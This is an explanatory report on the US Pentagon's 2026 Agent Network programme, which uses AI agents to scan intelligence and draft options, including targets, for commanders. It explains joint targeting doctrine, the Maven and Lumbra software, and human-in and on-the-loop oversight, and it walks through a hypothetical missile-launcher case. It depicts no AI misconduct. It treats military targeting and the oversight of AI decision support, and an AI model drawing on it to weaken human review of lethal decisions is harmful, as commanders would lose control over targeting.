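# Agent Network: the Pentagon's AI agents for battle management and targeting

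## What are battle management, targeting and AI agents?

Agent Network is a US military programme in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, including possible targets. An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as searches and databases. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched the programme in June 2026. Its launch release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, lists battle management, decision support and targeting as the programme's uses.

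Battle management means tracking a military operation as it unfolds and directing forces within it. Decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision, which a person then makes. Targeting means choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The response can be a bomb, radio jamming, a cyberattack or even a conversation with a local leader.

The fullest public account of how the US military does this work is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations that involve more than one armed service. A newer edition has replaced it, but reading current joint publications online requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025. The procedures below therefore come from the 2018 edition, and some details may have changed.

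### From intelligence to a decision

In the US military, departments such as the Army organise, train and equip troops, then provide them to combatant commands, which conduct operations. Orders run from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the four-star officer who leads each command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The primer counted eleven combatant commands, seven responsible for a region of the world and the others for a function, such as special operations.

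A commander works through a staff with numbered directorates. The intelligence directorate (J-2) sets priorities for what to collect, analyses the results and estimates what the enemy might do. The operations directorate (J-3) works from an operations centre and runs the current fight, which usually means the present 24 hours. The plans directorate (J-5) handles longer-range planning. Other directorates cover supplies and the effects on civilians, and a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law.

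Suppose J-2 learns that an enemy missile unit has left its base. Planners use that report to develop courses of action, or possible plans, such as striking the launchers, moving ships out of their range, or continuing to watch. Each plan lists the forces it needs and its risks. The commander picks one, changes it or asks for another, and the staff then write orders to carry out the chosen plan. The Pentagon says Agent Network is meant to shorten the time between the report and the options.

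### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs' version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a truck that carries and fires ballistic missiles might be hiding somewhere in a forest.

In the find step, a radar aircraft detects a large vehicle on a road where intelligence staff expected launchers to hide. The vehicle is still only an "emerging target", which could be a launcher or a timber lorry. If nobody can identify it, the search continues.

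To fix the truck, staff point more sensors at it. They need a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how much time they have to strike it, such as the twenty minutes before it reaches a tunnel. A drone then tracks it. If the drone loses the truck under trees, staff have to fix it again, and may have to find it again first.

Staff make most of the decisions in the target step. Operations staff confirm that a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when the military may use force. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, and compare the weapons that could arrive in time. Someone recommends an option, and someone with the authority to approve it does so.

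In the engage step, the order goes to an aircraft crew, who must receive and understand it. Checks on the truck's identity continue during the attack, because a change on the ground may alter the decision. Staff then assess the strike by checking whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. If they confirm a miss, they may get permission to attack again.

The steps can overlap, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly all of them. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mainly require sensors and analysts' time, while targeting and engaging require labour, forces and decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the target step can be slow because it must meet so many requirements. Software that only finds launchers sooner could therefore leave staff with more launchers awaiting a decision.

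### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The forest case is dynamic targeting, which deals with opportunities that appear during the current operation. Deliberate targeting is for targets that staff know about and plan for in advance. If the same missile unit had a fuel depot, staff could study it for days, choose the exact points to hit and schedule the attack for a set hour. They could also prepare the attack without scheduling it and hold it ready, in which case doctrine calls the depot an on-call target.

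The same general standards for intelligence apply to both kinds of targeting, but staff may know less about a dynamic target when the strike goes ahead than they would about a planned one. Under the manual, they need enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack.

A mobile launcher falls partly under both headings, because commanders know it exists but not where it is. A commander can therefore name such launchers in advance as "time-sensitive targets", which take priority over other work, and decide beforehand how much risk to civilians and friendly forces is acceptable. The Joint Chiefs' published doctrine treats this preparation as the key to acting fast, and says staff should do as much of the coordinating and deciding as they can before the launcher appears.

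### Who nominates, checks and approves a target

The manual gives the main authority to the "joint force commander", who may head a combatant command or a smaller force within that command. The commanders of the land, sea, air and special operations components nominate targets, as do national agencies, supporting commands and the joint force commander's staff.

For a planned target, staff open an electronic folder that holds intelligence, operational planning and legal information. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target becomes a candidate. Intelligence agencies may then vet it, which means checking whether the place does what the staff think it does. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may also have a civilian use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. The commander can still order the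 attack whatever the agencies conclude.

Validation is a required step in which a board or similar body checks each candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go onto one of two lists, depending on whether restrictions apply to attacking them. A restriction might ban a certain weapon or require consulting another agency first. Hospitals, schools, embassies of countries outside the war and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list.

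Validated targets are not always attacked. Components choose from them for a given period, such as one day of air operations, and staff merge the choices into one ranked list. A coordination board, normally led by a deputy commander, the operations director or a component commander, reviews the ranking. The joint force commander then approves, changes or rejects the list, or delegates that power.

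The staff judge advocate advises on the law but cannot approve the strike. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property), and the commander weighs this against the strike's military value. The Joint Chiefs write that when civilians may die, the decision "will not be determined solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the region, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

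In dynamic targeting, fewer people answer the same questions in less time. Only the joint force commander can designate a target as time-sensitive. The decision to attack a particular launcher can be made at a much lower level, and the Joint Chiefs advise giving it to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crew. Component commanders can normally change the day's plan as well, within the guidance they already have. "A commander approved it" can therefore mean that a senior general signed a list the day before or that an officer at a subordinate post decided within minutes. The Pentagon's assurance that Agent Network keeps commanders "in charge of every decision" is consistent with either case.

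### Language models, agents and orchestration

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a question, it produces one likely token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It has no information about this morning's events unless someone supplies text about them.

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that the model applies the same mechanical procedure to easy and hard questions and can do only a limited amount of calculation per token. Agents work around that limit by spreading a hard problem over many tokens and by passing part of it to a different program, such as a database or a calculator.

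An agent is a language model running in a loop. Suppose an analyst types: "Which missile launchers have left their base since midnight, and which of our aircraft could reach them?" The model receives this task and a list of tools. It produces a request to use one of them, perhaps to search the night's imagery reports. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then processes the longer input and produces a second request, for aircraft positions. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or steps.

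The model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into searches, messages or commands. An agent can therefore do only what its tools allow. A model with only search tools can look things up and report to the analyst, but the same model can move a drone if one of its tools sends the drone orders.

Everyday agents do simpler tasks, such as Defense One's examples of a scheduled search and an email campaign. The Pentagon already offers its staff a tool called Agent Designer for building their own agents. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the tool is open to all three million personnel and requires no coding. The agents they build can carry out multi-step tasks using several sources of data, such as drafting a report after an exercise. Agent Designer is a separate product from Agent Network, but it shows what the Pentagon means by "agent".

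Larger tasks may need several agents, and orchestration software runs them together. It assigns the work, controls which data each agent may access, and logs what each one does. In the launcher case, one agent might search radar reports while another compares the location with the no-strike list and a third works out which aircraft have enough fuel. The orchestration software would pass results between them and assemble the answer. An officer could later use the log to trace a wrong answer to the report or agent that produced it.

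That division of labour is an illustration. The Pentagon gave a more general description in its launch release. It confirmed that Agent Network is a network of agents, that one of its suppliers makes orchestration technology, and that the programme builds on the work behind the Maven Smart System, which combines military data on one map.

### Informing, recommending and acting

Software can play three roles in a decision. It informs when it marks the launcher on a map and shows the evidence. It recommends when it ranks possible responses or proposes one. It acts when it changes something in the world without waiting for a person, whether it releases a weapon or only turns a camera towards the truck.

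Informing a commander is hard to separate from recommending an action. If twenty responses are possible and the screen shows three, the software has already ruled out seventeen, even if it doesn't rank the three, and the commander may never learn of the others. This matters most at the target step of the kill chain, where staff draw up options before anyone approves one.

The Pentagon says Agent Network provides information and recommendations. It says the agents turn findings into "clearly presented options" and the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon's release does not address smaller actions, such as redirecting a sensor or sending a request to another unit.

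Two common phrases describe a person's role. A system with a human "in the loop" waits for someone's approval before it acts. If the human is "on the loop", the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. In the forest case, an officer in the loop must authorise the attack before the missile leaves the aircraft. An officer on the loop would see the attack begin and have until impact, at the latest, to call it off.

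One system can combine the two. An officer might let agents redirect cameras under supervision but require approval for every strike, so the phrases make sense only when applied to a particular step. They also leave out how long the officer has to decide and how much of the evidence the officer sees. An officer counts as in the loop whether they have ten seconds and a single picture or an hour and the whole target folder.

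## What did the Pentagon launch in June 2026, and why then?

The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set up the project on 9 January in a six-page memo to senior leaders and commanders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Agent Network was one of seven projects he ordered in the memo, and he gave each of them six months to hold a first demonstration by users.

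### The January strategy

Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" military. He wrote that staff should redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first designed, rather than just add AI to the existing ones. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers intend, and officials often use to mean agreement between offices. In either sense, he wanted delivery to start before every problem was solved.

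Some of Hegseth's department-wide orders matter especially for a network of agents. An agent can search only the data it can reach, and military organisations keep much of their data in separate systems. Hegseth authorised the Pentagon AI office, formally the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), to direct the release of any department data to users with a security clearance and a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Under the same Department of War memo, the office must arrange for troops to have access to new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. If Agent Network follows that rule, the model inside a given agent could change several times a year, and staff would have to learn the weaknesses of each new one.

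The office must measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and those measures will largely determine which systems get more funding. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a funding review. Hegseth also required an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, which lets the Pentagon use a product for any purpose the law allows. He set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

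The seven Pace-Setting Projects (PSPs) were supposed to show the rest of the department how to work at this speed.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | A competition in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | AI-based simulation, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
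| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | A change in how the US deters adversaries, from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Commercial AI models for all three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A standard method for building and deploying agents that do the department's internal work |

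Two of these projects produce AI agents, so their numbers are easy to confuse. Cameron Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon AI office, reported more than 60,000 agents across the department in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee on 14 May. He was describing Agent Factory, a part of GenAI.mil whose agents do things like look up passages of US law, so the figure doesn't indicate the size of Agent Network.

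Each PSP has a single leader, who works with a sponsoring organisation and shows progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The Department of War memo also requires an "initial demonstration by transition-partner user(s)" within six months, by 9 July 2026. Hegseth did not explain the phrase, but it presumably means that people from the organisation due to take over the product must show it working, not only its developers.

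### The June announcement

The Pentagon published its launch release two weeks before that deadline. According to the Department of War, the Pentagon AI office leads Agent Network in partnership with Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. The Pentagon did not explain what the partner commands do. They might be supplying data, testing early versions or already using the agents in their operations centres.

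In May, Stanley had told Congress that the Pacific command, also called Indo-Pacific Command, was a "co-lead" of Agent Network. His office was also giving the command money and technical help for its own tools, including the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which supports decisions about supplies and risk. He did not make clear whether that tool belongs to Agent Network. He also mentioned a separate "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command, meant to improve decisions and automate processes. Six weeks later, the Pentagon listed European Command as a partner in Agent Network. The two efforts may have merged by then, or the command may have been working on both.

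The Pentagon describes what the agents do in one sentence of the Department of War release. According to the release, they "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". Unlike an agent that waits for an analyst to type a question, these agents would need software to start them whenever a new report arrived, or every few minutes. Someone would also have to decide which developments are worth a commander's attention. The Pentagon gave no example of such a development or of an option the agents might present.

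It is also unclear what happens "within seconds". The phrase most naturally refers to the time between an agent finding something and the options appearing on a screen. That would exclude the time needed to collect the intelligence beforehand and to carry out legal and collateral-damage checks afterwards. Elsewhere in the release, the Pentagon promises more broadly to cut the time it takes "to identify a critical development and act", but gives no figure.

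The Pentagon says the system does not select or strike targets by itself, and Stanley promises to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The Pentagon also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but it does not name a tester or say what standard the system must meet. It names two companies whose work the programme builds on, Palantir and Lumbra, but does not name any of the AI models, give a budget or report any measured results.

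### From experiment to "operational scale"

In January, Hegseth ordered "development and experimentation" with agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". By June, the Pentagon no longer mentioned experimentation or campaign planning, and it had added targeting to battle management and decision support as a named use.

Naming targeting made the programme's purpose clearer but probably did not widen its scope. Hegseth's wording already covered targeting, because the kill chain includes choosing a target and attacking it. By 3 April, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) had also used the word in public, stating on its website that it had "launched Agent Network" with the Pacific command. It described a phased approach that would begin with "establishing an agent framework and deploying initial targeting agents within the first year".

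The bigger difference is in how finished the project sounds. Development and fielding of Agent Network both seem to have been unfinished, since Stanley said "we are building" the network and the Pentagon promised testing during both stages. The Department of War release mentions no unit, exercise or operation that had used the agents, and no demonstration by users of the kind that Hegseth had ordered. But a reader could reasonably conclude that commanders were already using the network, because Stanley called it "warfighting AI at operational scale" in the release and the Pentagon wrote that the new capability "utilizes" agents to scan its systems. The word "operational" also appears next to "U.S. Government systems", but there it describes Lumbra's orchestration technology, not Agent Network as a whole. Defense One, which took its facts about the system from the release, wrote that the tools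 "will" scan intelligence feeds.

The Pentagon also used "launched" too loosely for the word to help much. By April, the website listed Agent Network as launched, and the CDAO still had that line there the day before the June release. In May, Stanley told Congress that his office had launched all seven PSPs. That month, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that the office had rolled out one of them, GenAI.mil. Both statements can be true if launching a project means starting work on it.

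The phases on the website also suggest this. If the "first year" began with Hegseth's memo, it runs until January 2027, and the Pentagon could have announced Agent Network in June with a framework in place but before anyone had a targeting agent. This is an inference from a single line of website text, and some staff may already have been using early agents.

The Pentagon has given more specific results for other PSPs than for Agent Network. The CDAO said that Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days, and that GenAI.mil has a million users. It reported only "tangible results" for Agent Network, without listing any.

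### Why June?

The Pentagon did not say in the release why it chose that date. The most likely reason is Hegseth's deadline, because the office had two weeks left to show progress and so had an obvious motive to announce it. But he had asked for a demonstration to senior officials, which does not require a press release, and the announcement is not evidence that the demonstration took place.

The war with Iran is a weaker explanation. Stanley said his office began supporting the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, in February, so the war cannot be why Hegseth ordered the project in January. The war may have made the Pentagon keener to publicise the project. Stanley told Congress that the campaign had already proved the value of military AI and that the remaining question was how to spread it across the department. But Central Command, which covers the region where the campaign took place, is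 not one of Agent Network's three partners, and the Pentagon did not mention the war in the launch release.

Competition with China is also part of the background. Stanley listed deterring China among the AI strategy's aims, which fits the Pacific command's early role. That aim does not explain why the announcement came in June rather than in April, when the website already described the project as launched.

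### Details from the trade press

Lisbeth Perez, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, wrote that Agent Network would start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The agents would recommend courses of action and speed up work that staff now coordinate by hand. Units would get agents through a common network instead of each building their own tools.

None of this is in the launch release. Perez attributed it to unnamed "DOD officials", so it may come from a briefing or another document. A common network fits Stanley's description of an "interoperable network of AI agents". "Predictive targeting" is harder to assess because Perez did not define it. It could mean estimating where a missile launcher will be in an hour, which is a normal part of tracking, or predicting which places or people will become targets. Those uses would need different evidence and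 carry very different risks. The Pentagon's published descriptions of Agent Network do not show which one the officials meant.

Perez also wrote that humans would stay in "supervisory roles". That could mean an officer on the loop, whereas the Pentagon promised in its release that commanders would be in charge of every decision. The looser wording may be Perez's own, so it is weak evidence of a looser policy.

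*Agent Network*, an article by Potomac Officers Club, which organises events for defence contractors, calls the three commands "initial operating partners". The phrase makes it sound as if they were running the system, but the article gives no source for it and otherwise follows the release closely. The article also repeats an unnamed Pentagon source's figure of more than 100,000 agents in five weeks, but staff built those with Agent Designer, the separate tool on GenAI.mil.

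### Since the launch

Little news of Agent Network has been published since June. In mid-September the CDAO's website still described it in the words of Hegseth's January memo, as "development and experimentation", without mentioning targeting. The office may just have copied the memo, so this is not good evidence that the project had stayed experimental. Hegseth had required a single accountable leader for each project, but the Pentagon did not identify Agent Network's leader in the launch release. The CDAO page listed nine senior officials, including one who oversaw the PSPs and another responsible for warfighting projects in general, but none had the title of Agent Network leader.

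A week later Stanley and James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, spoke at a conference about Maven, the software on which Agent Network builds (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol said that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. He also described a shortage of computers secure enough for classified work. This could affect Agent Network, since agents that scan intelligence around the clock would need a good deal of that capacity. Neither official made that connection, and Harper's report doesn't mention Agent Network.

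Also in September, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The order did not mark a technical advance. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities. Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) that some experts find the government's term more aspirational than accurate.

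The Pentagon AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing operational programmes, industry solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption. The announcement mentioned Maven and the War Data Platform, the department's main system for sharing military data, but not Agent Network. This promise of continuity probably covers Agent Network too, since the office gave no sign of ending any project.

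The change of name made the office harder to follow from outside. Brandi Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its new website named only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, and no longer gave basic details of the team's priorities. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's programme director had left that post and that several other senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven, the software that underlies Agent Network.

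On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose name could be confused with Agent Network. The new headquarters would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained the planning team's 30 November memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team aims to send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating a new combatant command requires an act of Congress, but the team wrote that the defense secretary could delegate his existing powers without one.

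This command has no documented link to Agent Network. The planning memo, as Vincent describes it, is about building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Like any headquarters, a drone command would need intelligence and plans, so it could one day use Agent Network, but nothing published shows that anyone has planned for that. The command's mission is closer to that of Swarm Forge, which Stanley said his office was testing with the Pentagon's existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

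## How would the agents turn intelligence into options?

The Pentagon has not published a design for Agent Network, which is built on Palantir's Maven Smart System and orchestration software from Lumbra, a start-up founded in 2025. Public descriptions of these two systems show how such a network could work, but the Pentagon may be using only some of their features or combining them differently.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

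The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts cope with drone video. Some spent sixteen-hour days watching footage for small signs of a threat, Stanley told Congress. The project used computer-vision models to label people, vehicles and buildings in images. A Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur then worked out each object's coordinates and showed it on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

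The models could detect cars and people, but the project still fell short of its aim. Stanley, quoted in the online publication Pirate Wires, said the team had to abandon its assumption that AI would work once troops had it. Staff were still passing information on whiteboards, slides, paper, chat and email, so information from faster detections still moved slowly. The team sent engineers to work alongside troops and began redesigning the steps between a detection and a decision.

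Google, an early partner, left the project in 2018 after employees protested against its military work. Palantir took over soon afterwards as the main industry partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), which Matt Mande and Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped much of the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. During a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

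Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, watched a later session and interviewed participants. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software, soldiers tried it, and the developers used their feedback for the next version. For example, when a change in the weather made a detection algorithm less accurate, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. At least 21 companies took part in the development, so Maven was combining software from many suppliers well before Agent Network.

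"Maven" now refers to both the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise targets, and the Maven Smart System, the platform where people view and use the results. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon AI office managed the platform's text-based functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the whole platform moved under the AI office, which also leads Agent Network. By then every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

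### Putting many sources on one map

Many military sensors produce data in their own formats. Before Maven, analysts might have to consult several unconnected systems and collect printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS reports that by 2024, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources.

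Suppose a radar satellite detects a large vehicle, a drone camera films a truck nearby, and a listening post picks up a signal from a radio that a missile unit is known to use. Separate systems would store these as three unrelated entries. Software can convert them to a common format and attach them to one record, or "object", for a suspected launcher. The object has properties, such as its type, position and the time of the last sighting, and links to the image, the video and the radio report.

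Friendly forces can be objects too. If an aircraft's record includes its position, fuel and weapons, ordinary software can calculate whether it could reach the launcher. An analyst can click on the launcher's symbol and check the evidence behind it. But the three reports might describe three different vehicles, and combining them by mistake would make weak evidence look strong.

Maven covers more than targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that users of NATO's version can look up a friendly unit's supplies or social-media reports of local unrest. An agent drafting a plan would need this information as much as the enemy's location.

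Probasco found that Maven can restrict data and change the screen according to a user's role and security clearance, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Agents would need similar limits.

### From a detection to a strike

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a computer-vision model finds a possible target and the software draws a yellow box around it. A user selects the target and looks at the aircraft or other weapons available nearby. An algorithm can propose and rank them, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds.

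Stanley demonstrated this at a Palantir conference in March 2026 and summed up the procedure as "Left click, right click, left click", according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). He said the work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

The three-click figure measures the effort of using the software and excludes the time that a commander and a lawyer spend on the case. Probasco gives a fuller sequence, in which soldiers identify and locate potential targets, filter out those that are not lawful and valid, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. Maven carries the request through the chain of command for approval and can store the damage assessment afterwards. In the terms of the Joint Chiefs' manual, the authority to approve a nomination still comes from the commander.

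### Language models in Maven

Palantir added language models to Maven through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS uses unpublished Palantir documents to describe three of the platform's tools. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. Staff can use Maven Logic to build language-model functions without writing code.

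A computer-vision model might label a truck in each of a thousand images. A language model could then find a pattern in those labels, such as trucks leaving the same depot every Tuesday night. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models could find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

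A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed how an AI assistant might turn intelligence into options. An analyst asked the assistant about battlefield conditions, received information and possible courses of action, and used the same screen to carry parts of the plan forward. The scenario was fictional, and the demonstration showed planned features. NDTV, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, describes another demonstration in which an automatic alert reported unusual enemy activity and the analyst then questioned a chatbot.

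By March 2026, Palantir was describing actual connections between Maven and other companies' products. In one example, an outside AI system sent its detections to Maven, where users could ask Palantir's agents about them. In another, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Palantir's examples show that the products can be connected, but give little evidence of how good the recommendations are.

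European Command, one of Agent Network's three partners, has already worked with the Pentagon AI office to build the Decision Advantage Environment, which turns Maven into a command-and-control system that replaces the command's older shared map of operations. Stanley described the command's work on agents as the next step after such shared environments. That work could therefore start from data and screens the command's staff already use, although he did not say that Agent Network runs on this platform.

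### Lumbra's orchestration software

Lumbra calls its platform LumbraOS. Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, describes its three parts:

- Nebula coordinates the agents and traces each claim they make to the source data behind it.
- StarChart is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, with tags that mark how sensitive the information is.
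- Astrolabe enforces rules on the agents, tests them before use and continues to evaluate them afterwards.

The Pentagon did not say which of these parts Agent Network uses. Nebula is the most likely, because it is Lumbra's orchestration product and the Pentagon singled out the company's orchestration technology.

A Nebula user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the software divides the job among agents. They can pick out names and places in reports, look for connections, compare sources, check for fabricated claims and write a report. Lumbra's *Nebula*, a product page on Amazon's software marketplace, says the software scores every item for relevance, confidence, quality and provenance (where the item came from). A sharp satellite photo of a missile base might score well for quality and provenance but poorly for relevance if it is a week old and the question is where the launchers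 are now. The page does not explain how the software calculates the scores.

A claim that can be traced to its source is easier to check, but it can still be wrong. For example, an agent could drop the uncertainty in an image report by writing "launcher" where the report has "possible launcher". A check for invented sources would miss this because the link leads to a real report. To catch the error, an analyst would have to open the report, or another check would have to compare the wording.

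Lumbra wants its agents to combine "deterministic and non-deterministic" tools, according to its job advertisement *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform*. A deterministic tool, such as a distance calculator, always gives the same output for the same input, while a language model may summarise the same report differently each time. An orchestration system can leave arithmetic and permission checks to ordinary software and use language models to interpret text.

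Ordinary software can also enforce rules. If an agent requests a restricted file, a program between the agent and the database can check the agent's permissions and refuse. This is safer than only instructing the model to avoid the file, because the model may not follow the instruction. Lumbra has not said publicly how it divides this work. Wheatley attributes rule enforcement to Astrolabe, while the job site Simplify's *Lumbra* attributes data protection to Nebula.

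Lumbra also says customers can replace one AI model with another without rebuilding their workflows. That would help the Pentagon meet its 30-day deadline for providing new models.

### An invented case from report to options

This example is hypothetical, and the Pentagon has not confirmed that Agent Network works this way. During a crisis, a US command is watching a coastal missile battery with four launchers. Two US ships are within range. Staff have set the software to start the agents whenever a sensor detects a possible launcher outside the battery's base.

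**A report arrives.** At 02:14 a satellite produces a radar image of a road 40 kilometres from the base. A computer-vision model labels two vehicles in the image as possible launchers. Ordinary software adds their coordinates and the time, then puts them on the map. Because the vehicles match a rule set by the staff, the software also starts the agents and gives them a task. An analyst can correct the labels, and staff can change the rule if it produces too many alerts.

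**The agents retrieve related records.** They receive the new entry and must find out whether the battery has moved. One agent looks into the battery's recent activity, another into US forces nearby and a third into protected sites. Each agent's language model writes search requests. Ordinary software checks what the agent is allowed to see, runs the searches and returns the records with their sources and times.

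The output includes a photo taken at 01:50 that appears to show all four launchers at the base. It also includes a radio intercept from the day before, in which the battery received an order to prepare to move, and a month-old notice of an exercise on the same road. An analyst can inspect the searches and add information the agents missed, such as a phone call from an allied headquarters.

**They compare the records.** A language model lists where the records agree and conflict. The intercept suggests that the battery is moving, but the photo suggests that it is still at the base. A calculator computes that a launcher leaving just after the photo would have had to average 100 kilometres an hour to reach the road by 02:14, which is implausible for such a heavy vehicle.

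The model generates three explanations: the vehicles on the road are something else, the battery has more launchers than staff thought, or some of the objects at the base are decoys. It outputs a list of claims and explanations with links to the evidence. An analyst can reject an explanation or check whether the photo's timestamp is wrong.

**They flag the change.** The language model turns the comparison into a short alert: two possible launchers are on the road, but a photo from 24 minutes earlier appears to show all four at the base. Ordinary software confirms that the cited records exist and sends the alert to the intelligence officer on duty. The officer can dismiss it, ask for another image or pass it on. The software could wait for the officer's answer, or the agents could draft options in the meantime. Drafting early is faster but gives the officer less chance to stop a mistake before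 it shapes the plans.

**The agents draft three courses of action.** They work from the alert, the commander's guidance and Maven's data on US forces. Ordinary software calculates which aircraft could arrive in time and how far the ships would have to move, and checks the vehicles' location against the no-strike list. A language model uses the results to write the options, with a reason and a risk for each.

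| Course of action | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to identify the vehicles | The evidence conflicts, and a drone could arrive in 25 minutes | The vehicles could hide or fire first |
| Move both ships out of range | It protects the crews whichever explanation is right | The ships would leave their patrol area for several hours |
| Prepare a strike but wait for positive identification | It would save time if the vehicles turn out to be launchers | An aircraft would have to leave another mission |

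Planners can edit these drafts, remove one or add a fourth.

**An officer receives the options.** Ordinary software shows the three drafts beside the map and links each reason to its evidence. The language model can answer the officer's questions. The officer combines two of the drafts and decides to send the drone and move the ships. The output is that decision and a log of the records, drafts and edits behind it.

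Had the officer chosen to prepare a strike, staff would still have had to complete the kill chain's usual checks and approvals.

If the agents had not found the photo from 01:50, the intercept and the radar image would have seemed to agree, and preparing a strike would have looked like a stronger option. The officer could then have opened every link on the screen without learning that the photo existed.

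### What agents add to earlier Maven tools

Some of Maven's software already worked without being prompted. The original computer-vision models were meant to alert an analyst as soon as an object of interest appeared. After the alert, a person had to look up the unit's history, compare reports and ask for options. A chatbot made these tasks easier, but an analyst still had to decide what to ask.

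Agents that "continuously scan" the Pentagon's systems could do this middle part of the work by themselves. They could follow up minor reports when the analysts on duty are busy, and repeat the comparison whenever a new record arrives so the options aren't based on old information.

The rules that start the agents would be hard to set. If a rule covered every vehicle near a missile base, the duty officer could get too many alerts to check. A rule limited to confirmed launchers would have missed the two vehicles on the road. Whoever writes the rules would have to make in advance some of the judgements that analysts now make case by case.

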